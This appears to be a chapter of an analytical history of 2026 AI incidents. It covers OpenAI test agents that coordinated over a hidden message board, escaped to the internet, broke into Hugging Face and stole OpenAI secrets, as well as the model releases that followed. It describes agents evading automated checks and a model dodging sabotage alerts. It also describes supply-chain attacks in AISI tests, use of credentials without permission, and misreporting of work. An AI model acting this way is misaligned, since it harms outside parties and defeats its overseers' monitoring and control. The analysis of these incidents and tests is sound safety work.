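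On 27 June a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for this test to measure the models' full ability. The responders found that the agents were exchanging messages and using the shared software to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

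The agents carried on, and their activity crashed the software late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the system and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a day later, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. Anyone who noticed only after the break-in began would therefore have had little time to intervene.

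The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and 700 of them took part in the attack. But OpenAI had asked the two organisations to look only at 7–13 July. Press accounts of the May and June signals, such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, rely on OpenAI's own report, so no one has independently investigated what its staff knew before the tests resumed.

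### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached its data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on its internal systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

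Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected this with Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. According to Reuters' sources, cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), OpenAI noticed what its agent had done only after the FBI had been notified.

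The alert of 19 July concerned a later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's monitoring had missed the break-in at Hugging Face, and the company might have taken longer to make the connection if Hugging Face had said nothing about it.

### Warnings to executives

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives, worried that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, New York Times, September 2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to the full report, carried by DT Next. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols in response.

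The Times saw the emails, which makes this better evidence than most of the anonymous accounts of GPT-4o's launch. It did not publish the emails in full, though, and the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, did not dispute the exchange in the remarks the Times quoted. He said the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them, and recognises "a need to move faster".

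The emails correctly described the weakness, though they didn't predict a particular break-in. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post accompanying the technical report, these monitors covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not the evaluations involved in the incident. Extending them would have required more computing power and perhaps more time, a tradeoff OpenAI accepted after the attack.

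The Financial Times reported a broader warning in July. More than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter said OpenAI had adopted increasingly aggressive training methods to compete with Anthropic on cybersecurity. Some said OpenAI had been warned that its approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident", because models had escaped from test environments before, according to the extract in OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*. The extract does not identify who gave the warning, who received it or when. One person connected with OpenAI blamed underestimated capabilities, poor security preparation and an extremely fast race, according to Forsal.pl's *Model OpenAI przełamał zabezpieczenia. Eksperci mówią o „sygnale ostrzegawczym”*, a Polish summary of the same report.

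At least one engineer, Abhishek Bhardwaj, discussed the general danger in public. He gave a conference talk on OpenAI's test environments on 1 July, four days after the on-call staff let the test run. According to The Stack, he said models might become overzealous in trying to help and attempt to take control of the system they were running on. OpenAI acknowledged The Stack's questions about its monitoring but did not answer them.

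Outsiders also warned OpenAI about its security. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats on a compromised device. Its report made no progress until one of its analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. Neither flaw led to the July attack, but a company that relies on personal contacts to get warnings to the right engineer will probably miss some.

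### Where the response broke down

| Signal | Time before the break-in | Did staff notice? | How did they interpret it? | Did testing stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and internet access, late May | About 46 days | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Alert of 27 June | 14 days | Yes | As activity that did not require a stop | No |
| Compromised software, 5 July | 6 days | Yes | As a security flaw to repair | For about two days |
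| Renewed internet access, 8 July | 3 days | No | – | No |

OpenAI noticed the problem three times before it missed the renewed activity in July. Jason Keirstead, a security executive who spoke to The Stack in July, thought OpenAI had not monitored the environment beyond recording the models' output. But the August report showed that monitoring had worked at least once, two weeks before the attack. METR and Redwood found that the agents put less effort into avoiding people than into evading automated checks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Someone reading the agents' messages between 8 and 11 July would therefore have had a good chance of catching them.

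The responders on 27 June had most of the important facts, but these were hard to interpret because signs of hacking are normal in a hacking test. Israel's analysts had a similar problem in 1973, when Egyptian troops massed at the Suez Canal during what looked like another annual exercise. OpenAI's responders needed to know whether the agents were attacking their assigned target or the systems around it. They knew the agents were moving around the network, so they may have believed that the outer defences would hold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders cannot tell why the employees thought it safe to continue.

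OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the incident of 5 July did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Yet the internal team had seen an agent using the board in May, and the responders had identified it in June. Without this information, the leaders repaired a flaw and restarted the tests. If they had known that agents had spent weeks looking for ways out and sharing what they found, they would have had reason to doubt that closing a few routes was enough.

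By July, waiting had also made the problem harder to fix. The prototype that led the attack had trained while the message board and internet access were available, and OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication rose during one of its training runs. A halt in late May might have kept the model from learning to communicate this way, whereas the July repairs could only remove some of the means of doing so.

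**Authority to stop tests.** OpenAI has not said who took the on-call staff's advice in June, or who could have overruled it. Its plan to clarify who may pause or restart a test suggests that this was unclear. The two employees lacked the authority, and the executives who had it were concerned about the release schedule. According to OpenAI employees, Stuckey and the company's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and Sam Altman was not closely involved. The Times does not identify which executives answered the emails.

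### How much of this is hindsight?

Unlike readers of the timeline today, the staff on call on 27 June did not know which alerts mattered, and they may have handled many that came to nothing. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many similar alerts were harmless, so it is hard to judge how unreasonable their decision was.

Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping the test for a day would have cost OpenAI $400,000 and that a break-in would cost it $40 million in investigations, delayed research and lost trust. Stopping is then worthwhile if more than one such alert in 100 precedes a break-in. If the true rate was one in 50, the staff should have stopped the test, even though 49 out of 50 such stops would have seemed a waste of money. If it was one in 1,000, they were right to continue, at least in terms of the company's own costs.

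They also had the cheaper option of pausing for an hour to ask other teams whether they had seen anything similar. The pause might have cost $20,000, which would be worthwhile even if only one alert in 2,000 was serious, provided an hour was long enough to discover the problem.

Different people knew about different signals, so asking around could have greatly changed the estimated risk. Suppose a series of tests has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a break-in, and that each of the three signals, in May, June and early July, is five times as likely if a break-in is coming than if one isn't. Someone who knows about only one signal should put the chance at about 0.5%, which is below the 1% needed to justify stopping for a day. Someone who knows about all three should put it at about 11%, if the signals are independent. The real signals came from related behaviour, so the combined figure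 should be lower, but it would have to fall below 1% before continuing became the better choice.

Hindsight is a weaker excuse for what happened in July, because responders confirmed a serious compromise on 5 July. By 27 June, they had already traced the activity to agents misusing internal systems. The fair comparison is with other alerts that responders had investigated and confirmed, which were probably far fewer than alerts overall.

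OpenAI's technical report states that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying post says they "should have". The second wording is an admission that the company made a mistake.

The new safeguards may also seem more effective in hindsight than they would have been. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had used its knowledge of what the agents did to improve the monitors in its investigation, and a known incident is easier to detect than an unfamiliar one. That alert would also have come after the three warnings that staff had already received, and it would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test.

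### What changed after July

By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the family of prototypes involved, apart from one version that it found and stopped on 29 July. In August it announced a pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and alignment work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its findings on 26 August. OpenAI acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research". If executives had resisted better monitoring to protect the release schedule, the resulting delay was probably longer than the one monitoring would have caused.

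On 27 June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Those staff can end the experiment, and they are expected to pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

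This change is sensible because responders no longer need to estimate how likely a break-in is. It will cause more unnecessary pauses, and if nearly all the alerts are false, tired staff may start dismissing them quickly to keep an experiment running. OpenAI could let outsiders check for this by publishing how many severe alerts there were each quarter, how many led to a pause, and how many proved harmless. The same figures would help settle the argument about hindsight.

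The disclosure also warned other developers and prompted the search in which Anthropic discovered three break-ins by its own models. Mowshowitz explains in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that these models did not have to escape, because a miscommunication had left their test environment connected to the internet. In one of the three cases, the model realised that its target was real and stopped. Google and Meta have also revealed that their models attacked outside systems during tests.

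Anthropic acted on this warning quickly, probably because searching old records takes little effort and doesn't delay a launch. It had failed at an earlier stage than OpenAI, since it had not noticed the break-ins at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Times that the problem was partly specific to OpenAI, which seemed to have very bad security and sloppy training practices, but that other companies were not much better.

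### The alert of 20 September

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past the newly strengthened safeguards and reached the internet. An alert reportedly came after about 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI noticed the problem much faster in September than in July, when 11 days passed between the agents regaining internet access and the alert that exposed them. The time responders took to begin shutting down the tests improved less, from more than five and a half hours on 19 July to about half that in September. If the September alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule to apply, they should have paused the run about two hours earlier. Such a delay can matter, because on 19 July the agents obtained OpenAI's stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert.

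The 15-minute figure also applies only to an escape that the monitors caught. OpenAI later searched its records and found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected.

OpenAI responded far more strongly than it had in the summer. In June, staff had let a test continue after a similar discovery, and in July they had restarted testing within two days of a confirmed compromise. This time, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. The Press Trust of India reported that the pause also covered evaluations and other work in which those models used tools. Days later, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

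OpenAI had learned something, but ignoring a warning had also become riskier. By September, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company over the Hugging Face incident, and 15 states had told it to preserve its documents. A second public break-in would have been extremely damaging, so even an executive who was no better at judging alerts had good reason to stop. It would be a better sign of learning if OpenAI paused when a launch was close and no regulator was watching.

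Under its new procedures, OpenAI promises to escalate reports from employees who see a model misbehaving. But the two employees who wrote to the executives were warning about a missing safeguard, and had no incident to point to yet. OpenAI has not said whether an executive who received such an email today would have to do more than reply that the tests need to stay on schedule.

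## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026: one model released, one withheld

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about seven weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Two days before the release, it had given the model the highest cybersecurity rating in its safety framework, meaning it considered the model exceptionally dangerous without safeguards. Later that month, it cancelled the October release of an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the new model did not stay well enough within what users had authorised. That fault sounds much milder than the danger OpenAI saw in GPT-6 Astra.

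### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, so OpenAI paused internal projects that used Astra without the stricter controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests, and promised to let government agencies and safety organisations examine the model.

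OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the firmer evidence the company had by 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and discovered two unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also found new ways to compromise a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model.

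Outside testers found a similar jump in ability. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model made large gains on easy, medium and hard hacking tasks against real products, although it solved none of the hardest, "Elite" tasks. Three months after the launch, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had Astra attack a simulated company network with strong defences. Astra took control in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, the result suggests OpenAI was right to take its August warning seriously.

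### Why the highest rating did not stop the release

OpenAI's "Critical" rating describes what a model could do without safeguards. The company may still release a model with this rating if it judges that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself made that judgement about Astra, after delaying parts of the model's development and release for several weeks.

OpenAI had to consider both that criminals might use Astra to attack computer systems and that Astra might attack them without anyone asking it to. To guard against criminals, OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with other defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary customers got a model that was supposed to refuse such work but could still write software or fill in spreadsheets. Under the cost-loss rule, this is a much cheaper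 precaution than withholding the model, because OpenAI gave up a small part of the market instead of all of it. Anthropic had made a similar choice in June when it sold Fable 5 widely and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners.

The precaution works only if the model keeps refusing when users try to jailbreak it. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell almost fivefold. Some of that gap may come from the choice of questions, since OpenAI designed its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models.

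An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success, though real attempts are not independent. The tests also measured only the model's own refusals. OpenAI uses classifiers to block harmful requests, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and looks for abuse spread over several conversations. The 91.5% figure is good evidence that the model's refusals improved, but it is not the probability that a determined criminal would fail.

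OpenAI relied first on training and then on monitoring to guard against unauthorised actions by the model itself. It already monitored models' reasoning and actions internally, and it extended this monitoring to customers' tasks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. In one test, OpenAI told models to follow an odd rule in their written reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was moderately long, GPT-6 Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can change how it writes its reasoning on request may also be able to leave out evidence of misconduct.

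When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out secret sabotage in a copy of its systems, the model sometimes avoided triggering the alert that summons security staff. A more sensitive monitor with access to everything the model did detected almost all of the sabotage. OpenAI wrote that it would not accept a further decline beyond an unspecified limit unless it had new ways to show that its models were aligned. Its confidence in releasing Astra depended heavily on its other tests, which showed that the model misbehaved less often.

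### Two tests with opposite results

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the test its agents had been taking at the time, and planted decoys in the surrounding infrastructure. A model that failed to solve its assigned problem could attack a decoy to get a secret it had no permission to take. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never attacked them.

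OpenAI's system card gives a figure of 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest reasoning setting, while ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) reported 48% from OpenAI's launch announcement. Different settings might explain the difference. All three accounts give zero for Astra.

AISI reached a very different result in a report published on 28 September. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) tested whether the model would attack software projects unrelated to its task. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that its target depends on, so it can also harm everyone else who uses that software. AISI's interest came partly from an earlier incident during its own cyber testing, in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined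 why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack.

For the new test, AISI used an AI model to write 100 scenarios and ran each five times. In most of them, the model under test began with a summary of earlier attempts at a difficult hacking exercise, all of which had failed. The instructions listed the parts of the network it could attack. The internet was not on the list, but it appeared to have been left open. Another AI model simulated the replies from computers and people, so nothing real was at risk. AISI turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers to see what the model would do without them.

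According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

| | OpenAI's decoy test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Very hard hacking problems, with decoys in the test's own infrastructure | Hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed open |
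| Failure | A substantial attack on a decoy | An attempt to deliver harmful code to an outside project |
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards | Not blocking | Classifiers off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

AISI's design could have favoured the older model because Souly and colleagues singled out ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing. But ten scenarios out of 100 could account for at most 10 of Astra's 29 percentage points, so the difference between the models would remain.

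The scenarios were also meant to provoke bad behaviour, so 29.2% is far above the rate a customer should expect. In those ten scenarios, Astra went out of bounds in 26 of 50 runs under the original instructions. When AISI added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope, the number fell to 4 of 49. The clearer instruction prevented most of the attacks, but Astra disobeyed it in those four runs.

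### What OpenAI knew before the release

OpenAI knew about AISI's early findings before 28 September. AISI had tested Astra before the public release, and the system card of 3 September included a summary of the results. In those tests, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out the internet. AISI later made the simulation more realistic, which may explain part of the rise from 12% to 29.2%.

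OpenAI therefore had the warning in writing before it released the model, though with a lower figure. The card's summary did not compare Astra with earlier models, so OpenAI may not have known that Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. But even the lower figure was hard to reconcile with the claim that Astra was the company's best-aligned model.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary published on launch day, left out AISI's finding. It stated that Astra was better than its predecessor at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. A customer would have had to read far into a long system card to learn that a government tester had seen the opposite. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the result, but it belonged in the overview too, especially since the overview did mention the decline in monitorability.

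On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the card that finding no failures in its tests did not show that Astra would be reliable elsewhere. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software supply chain security company Socket, made the same point about the results.

### How both results can be right

The two tests tempted Astra with different targets. OpenAI's decoys were part of the exercise's own infrastructure, so attacking one resembled cheating on a test. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to imitate the decoy test, but its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned not to tamper with a test's infrastructure without learning to avoid attacking other people's software.

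Whether a limit was stated doesn't explain the results as well. Astra respected limits more often when AISI spelled them out, and in an OpenAI test it never tried to get around a second model that had explicitly blocked an action. But Astra also avoided the decoys, which OpenAI never told the models to avoid.

Each result is also less certain because Astra often suspected it was being tested. OpenAI's zero would be too reassuring if Astra behaved well because it expected to be watched, and AISI's 29.2% would be too alarming if it behaved badly because it thought nothing was real. Souly and colleagues think that belief may have led to some of the attacks. They still find the behaviour concerning, and AISI had pointed out in the system card that models in earlier incidents wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went out of bounds. A model that attacks only what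 it believes is simulated could therefore still attack a real system by mistake.

The decoy test provides some evidence in OpenAI's favour. Astra's reasoning about how the test worked was mostly about whether the problem was deliberately impossible, while GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about the decoys. That makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it had recognised the decoys as a trap. But the inference relies on Astra's written reasoning, which OpenAI had found less informative than its predecessor's.

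Apollo Research, which had advised against deploying an early Claude Opus 4, tested Astra for three days, less than half the time OpenAI's staff had to test GPT-4o. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often suspected it was being tested and the testing period was so short.

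OpenAI's most useful evidence about ordinary work came from replaying 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming agent. OpenAI let each model take the next step and had a monitor grade the result. The monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. Both rates are very low, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than its predecessor.

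A company with these results could reasonably conclude that Astra was safer for most programming, but whether it was safer overall depends on how often customers put it in situations like AISI's. Suppose, with invented figures, that customers give a model 100 million tasks, that one in 100,000 resembles AISI's scenarios, and that safeguards stop 95% of attacks. At AISI's rates, about 15 attacks by Astra would get past the safeguards, compared with about three by GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model that improved on nearly every task could still be more likely to cause a rare, serious incident.

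AISI's finding was therefore a good reason to strengthen monitoring and sandboxes, as Souly and colleagues recommend. It was a weaker reason to withhold Astra altogether, since the attacks happened in an artificial setting without the classifiers OpenAI would use in practice. The decoy result can support the claim that OpenAI fixed one known failure, but not the general claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope.

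### When persistence becomes overreach

Customers want an agent that keeps trying when its first approach fails. But some of the other approaches may be ones they would never have allowed, and an agent that tries everything will eventually try those too.

OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness to finish the task and a habit of treating anything not explicitly forbidden as permitted. In one replayed task, a user asked Astra to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Nobody had given it permission to use the key, though reading the messages may well have helped with the investigation. When Astra attacked in AISI's simulations, the reasons it gave included that nobody had explicitly forbidden the attack and that no other route was left.

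Scoring an agent on finished tasks can reward it for breaking rules. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agent gets 1,000 tasks and meets an obstacle in 100 of them. It has a permitted way around the obstacle in 30 of those tasks, but can finish the other 70 only by breaking a rule.

| Agent | Tasks finished | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up easily | 915 | 0 |
| Finds every permitted route, then stops | 930 | 0 |
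| Tries everything | 950 | 20 |

The third agent scores highest, but it beats the ideal agent only because it broke rules 20 times. A developer that trains its models to finish tasks and doesn't separately penalise overreach will push them to behave like the third agent.

Honest reporting matters for the same reason. If the third agent admits which rules it broke, the customer can undo the damage and give clearer instructions. If it reports only that it finished 950 tasks, the customer can't pick out the 20.

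Asking for permission should solve much of the problem if someone is there to answer. In the ten scenarios where Astra misbehaved most often, it asked for approval of a specific action in 82% of runs. The same automated message always told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra's habit of asking was an improvement, but AISI's set-up, a standard one for unattended agents, partly wasted it. A developer could make the default reply a refusal, though an agent left to work overnight would then get less done.

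A more capable model does not necessarily overreach more. In OpenAI tests that put a barrier such as an access error in the model's way, GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had less success with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing tasks, but worse at staying within its authorised scope and at telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at communicating about its work.

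The Critical rating concerned an ability, which OpenAI could keep from most customers by having the model refuse certain requests. The evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra showed a fault in how it carried out work that customers were supposed to give it. A classifier can recognise a request to break into a bank's computers much more easily than it can tell whether an assistant had permission to change a particular file. The best remedy was probably more training, which takes time.

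OpenAI also found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra in its own tests. With GPT-6 Astra, an outside body had reported overreach in an artificial setting, while OpenAI's tests showed improvement. An executive who wanted to launch GPT-6.1 Astra therefore had no better internal results to cite.

Timing may have mattered as much. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra 44 days after admitting its role in the Hugging Face break-in. At that point it could argue that the new model had played no part in the break-in and that the safeguards were stronger. That argument was harder to make by late September, because another model had reached the internet on 20 September despite the new safeguards. Australia's prime minister had also confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website for Medicare statistics. AISI published its report on the same day as the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI had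 released a model with a known tendency to exceed its authority, and the model had then done so in a customer's systems, the release would have been very hard to defend.

OpenAI also had much less to lose by waiting the second time. If it had withheld GPT-6 Astra, it would have had to keep relying on GPT-5.6 Sol to compete. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra meant giving up only the improvement over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI could continue to sell. In the same week, it also released GPT-6.1 Sol, a model for everyday work at about a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price per token.

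Suppose a serious incident would cost OpenAI $1 billion, and a seven-week delay that would prevent it would cost $250 million for GPT-6 Astra and $20 million for GPT-6.1 Astra. The delay would be worth its cost if the chance of an incident were above 25% for the first model or above 2% for the second. An executive who put the chance at 10% for both would release the first model and withhold the second, even if they had not become more cautious.

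All these explanations fit both decisions, so the decisions can't show which one mattered most. The fault was also partly commercial, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its work. Scores for GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model, on the same tests of scope and reporting would help separate the explanations. If Sol had shown a similar weakness and OpenAI released it anyway, cost and public attention would look more important than the test results. If it had done clearly better, OpenAI would seem to have applied a consistent standard. For now, the case is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a finished model when it has a decent substitute on sale, and weaker evidence about what it would do with a flagship it needed.

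### The successor

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but on 17 November, 50 days after the Journal's report, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg noted that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access, and that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Because OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, customers waited until mid-November instead of October for a better Astra.

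In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI claimed a score 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra's on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The company also cut the price per token by 20%. InfoCity, a Russian-language technology site, reports in *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) that both new models have the Critical rating in cybersecurity. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a High rating for its ability to speed up AI development, and that OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

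Help Net Security reported that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to take control of AISI's simulated company network, while GPT-6 Astra, the model it replaced, needed 42.6 hours and $429. AISI had told the models to attack the network, so the exercise measured their ability, not their restraint. Rerunning the supply-chain simulation on GPT-6.2 Astra with the same 100 scenarios would directly test whether the extra weeks fixed the fault that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

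## Calls to slow down, 2026: a warning shared by competitors

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra concerned a single model, and the company had another to sell in its place. Between July and November 2026, staff and executives at the leading AI companies gave a much broader warning that the whole field was improving its models faster than anyone could learn to control them. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those giving the warning. Both companies still released new flagship models that autumn, and both argued that a serious slowdown would need their rivals to join in.

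### The letter of July

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AI systems above a certain level of ability are developed, in one country or worldwide.

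The letter said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately, and asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop them, Fortune reported. It did not ask the employees who signed it to slow their own work. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi endorsed the request and noted that it was meant to prepare for future coordination, not to change the pace now.

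Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so it was not much of a protest against management. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single company from slowing down on its own. In June, Anthropic had been the first of these companies to call for a globally coordinated way to pause.

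### A resignation and an essay

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Newport, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). By the next day the post had more than 115 million views. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from exaggerating how powerful its products were. That is good evidence that he was sincere, but little help in judging whether he was right. He had not pointed to a particular model or test that an executive could investigate.

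Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. He wrote that people at the company "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. This is a full forecast, with both a probability and a time frame. Under the cost-loss rule, a 10% chance of everyone's death would justify almost any delay that removed the risk. So if Anthropic's leaders held similar views, something other than doubt about the danger kept them from stopping.

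Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he agreed with part of Coxon's complaint (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within six to 12 months (March to September 2027), a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no probability, and his claim was about what such a swarm could do, so the absence of such an attack by then would not prove him wrong.

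Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to learn much from. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study how to prevent it. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
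2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

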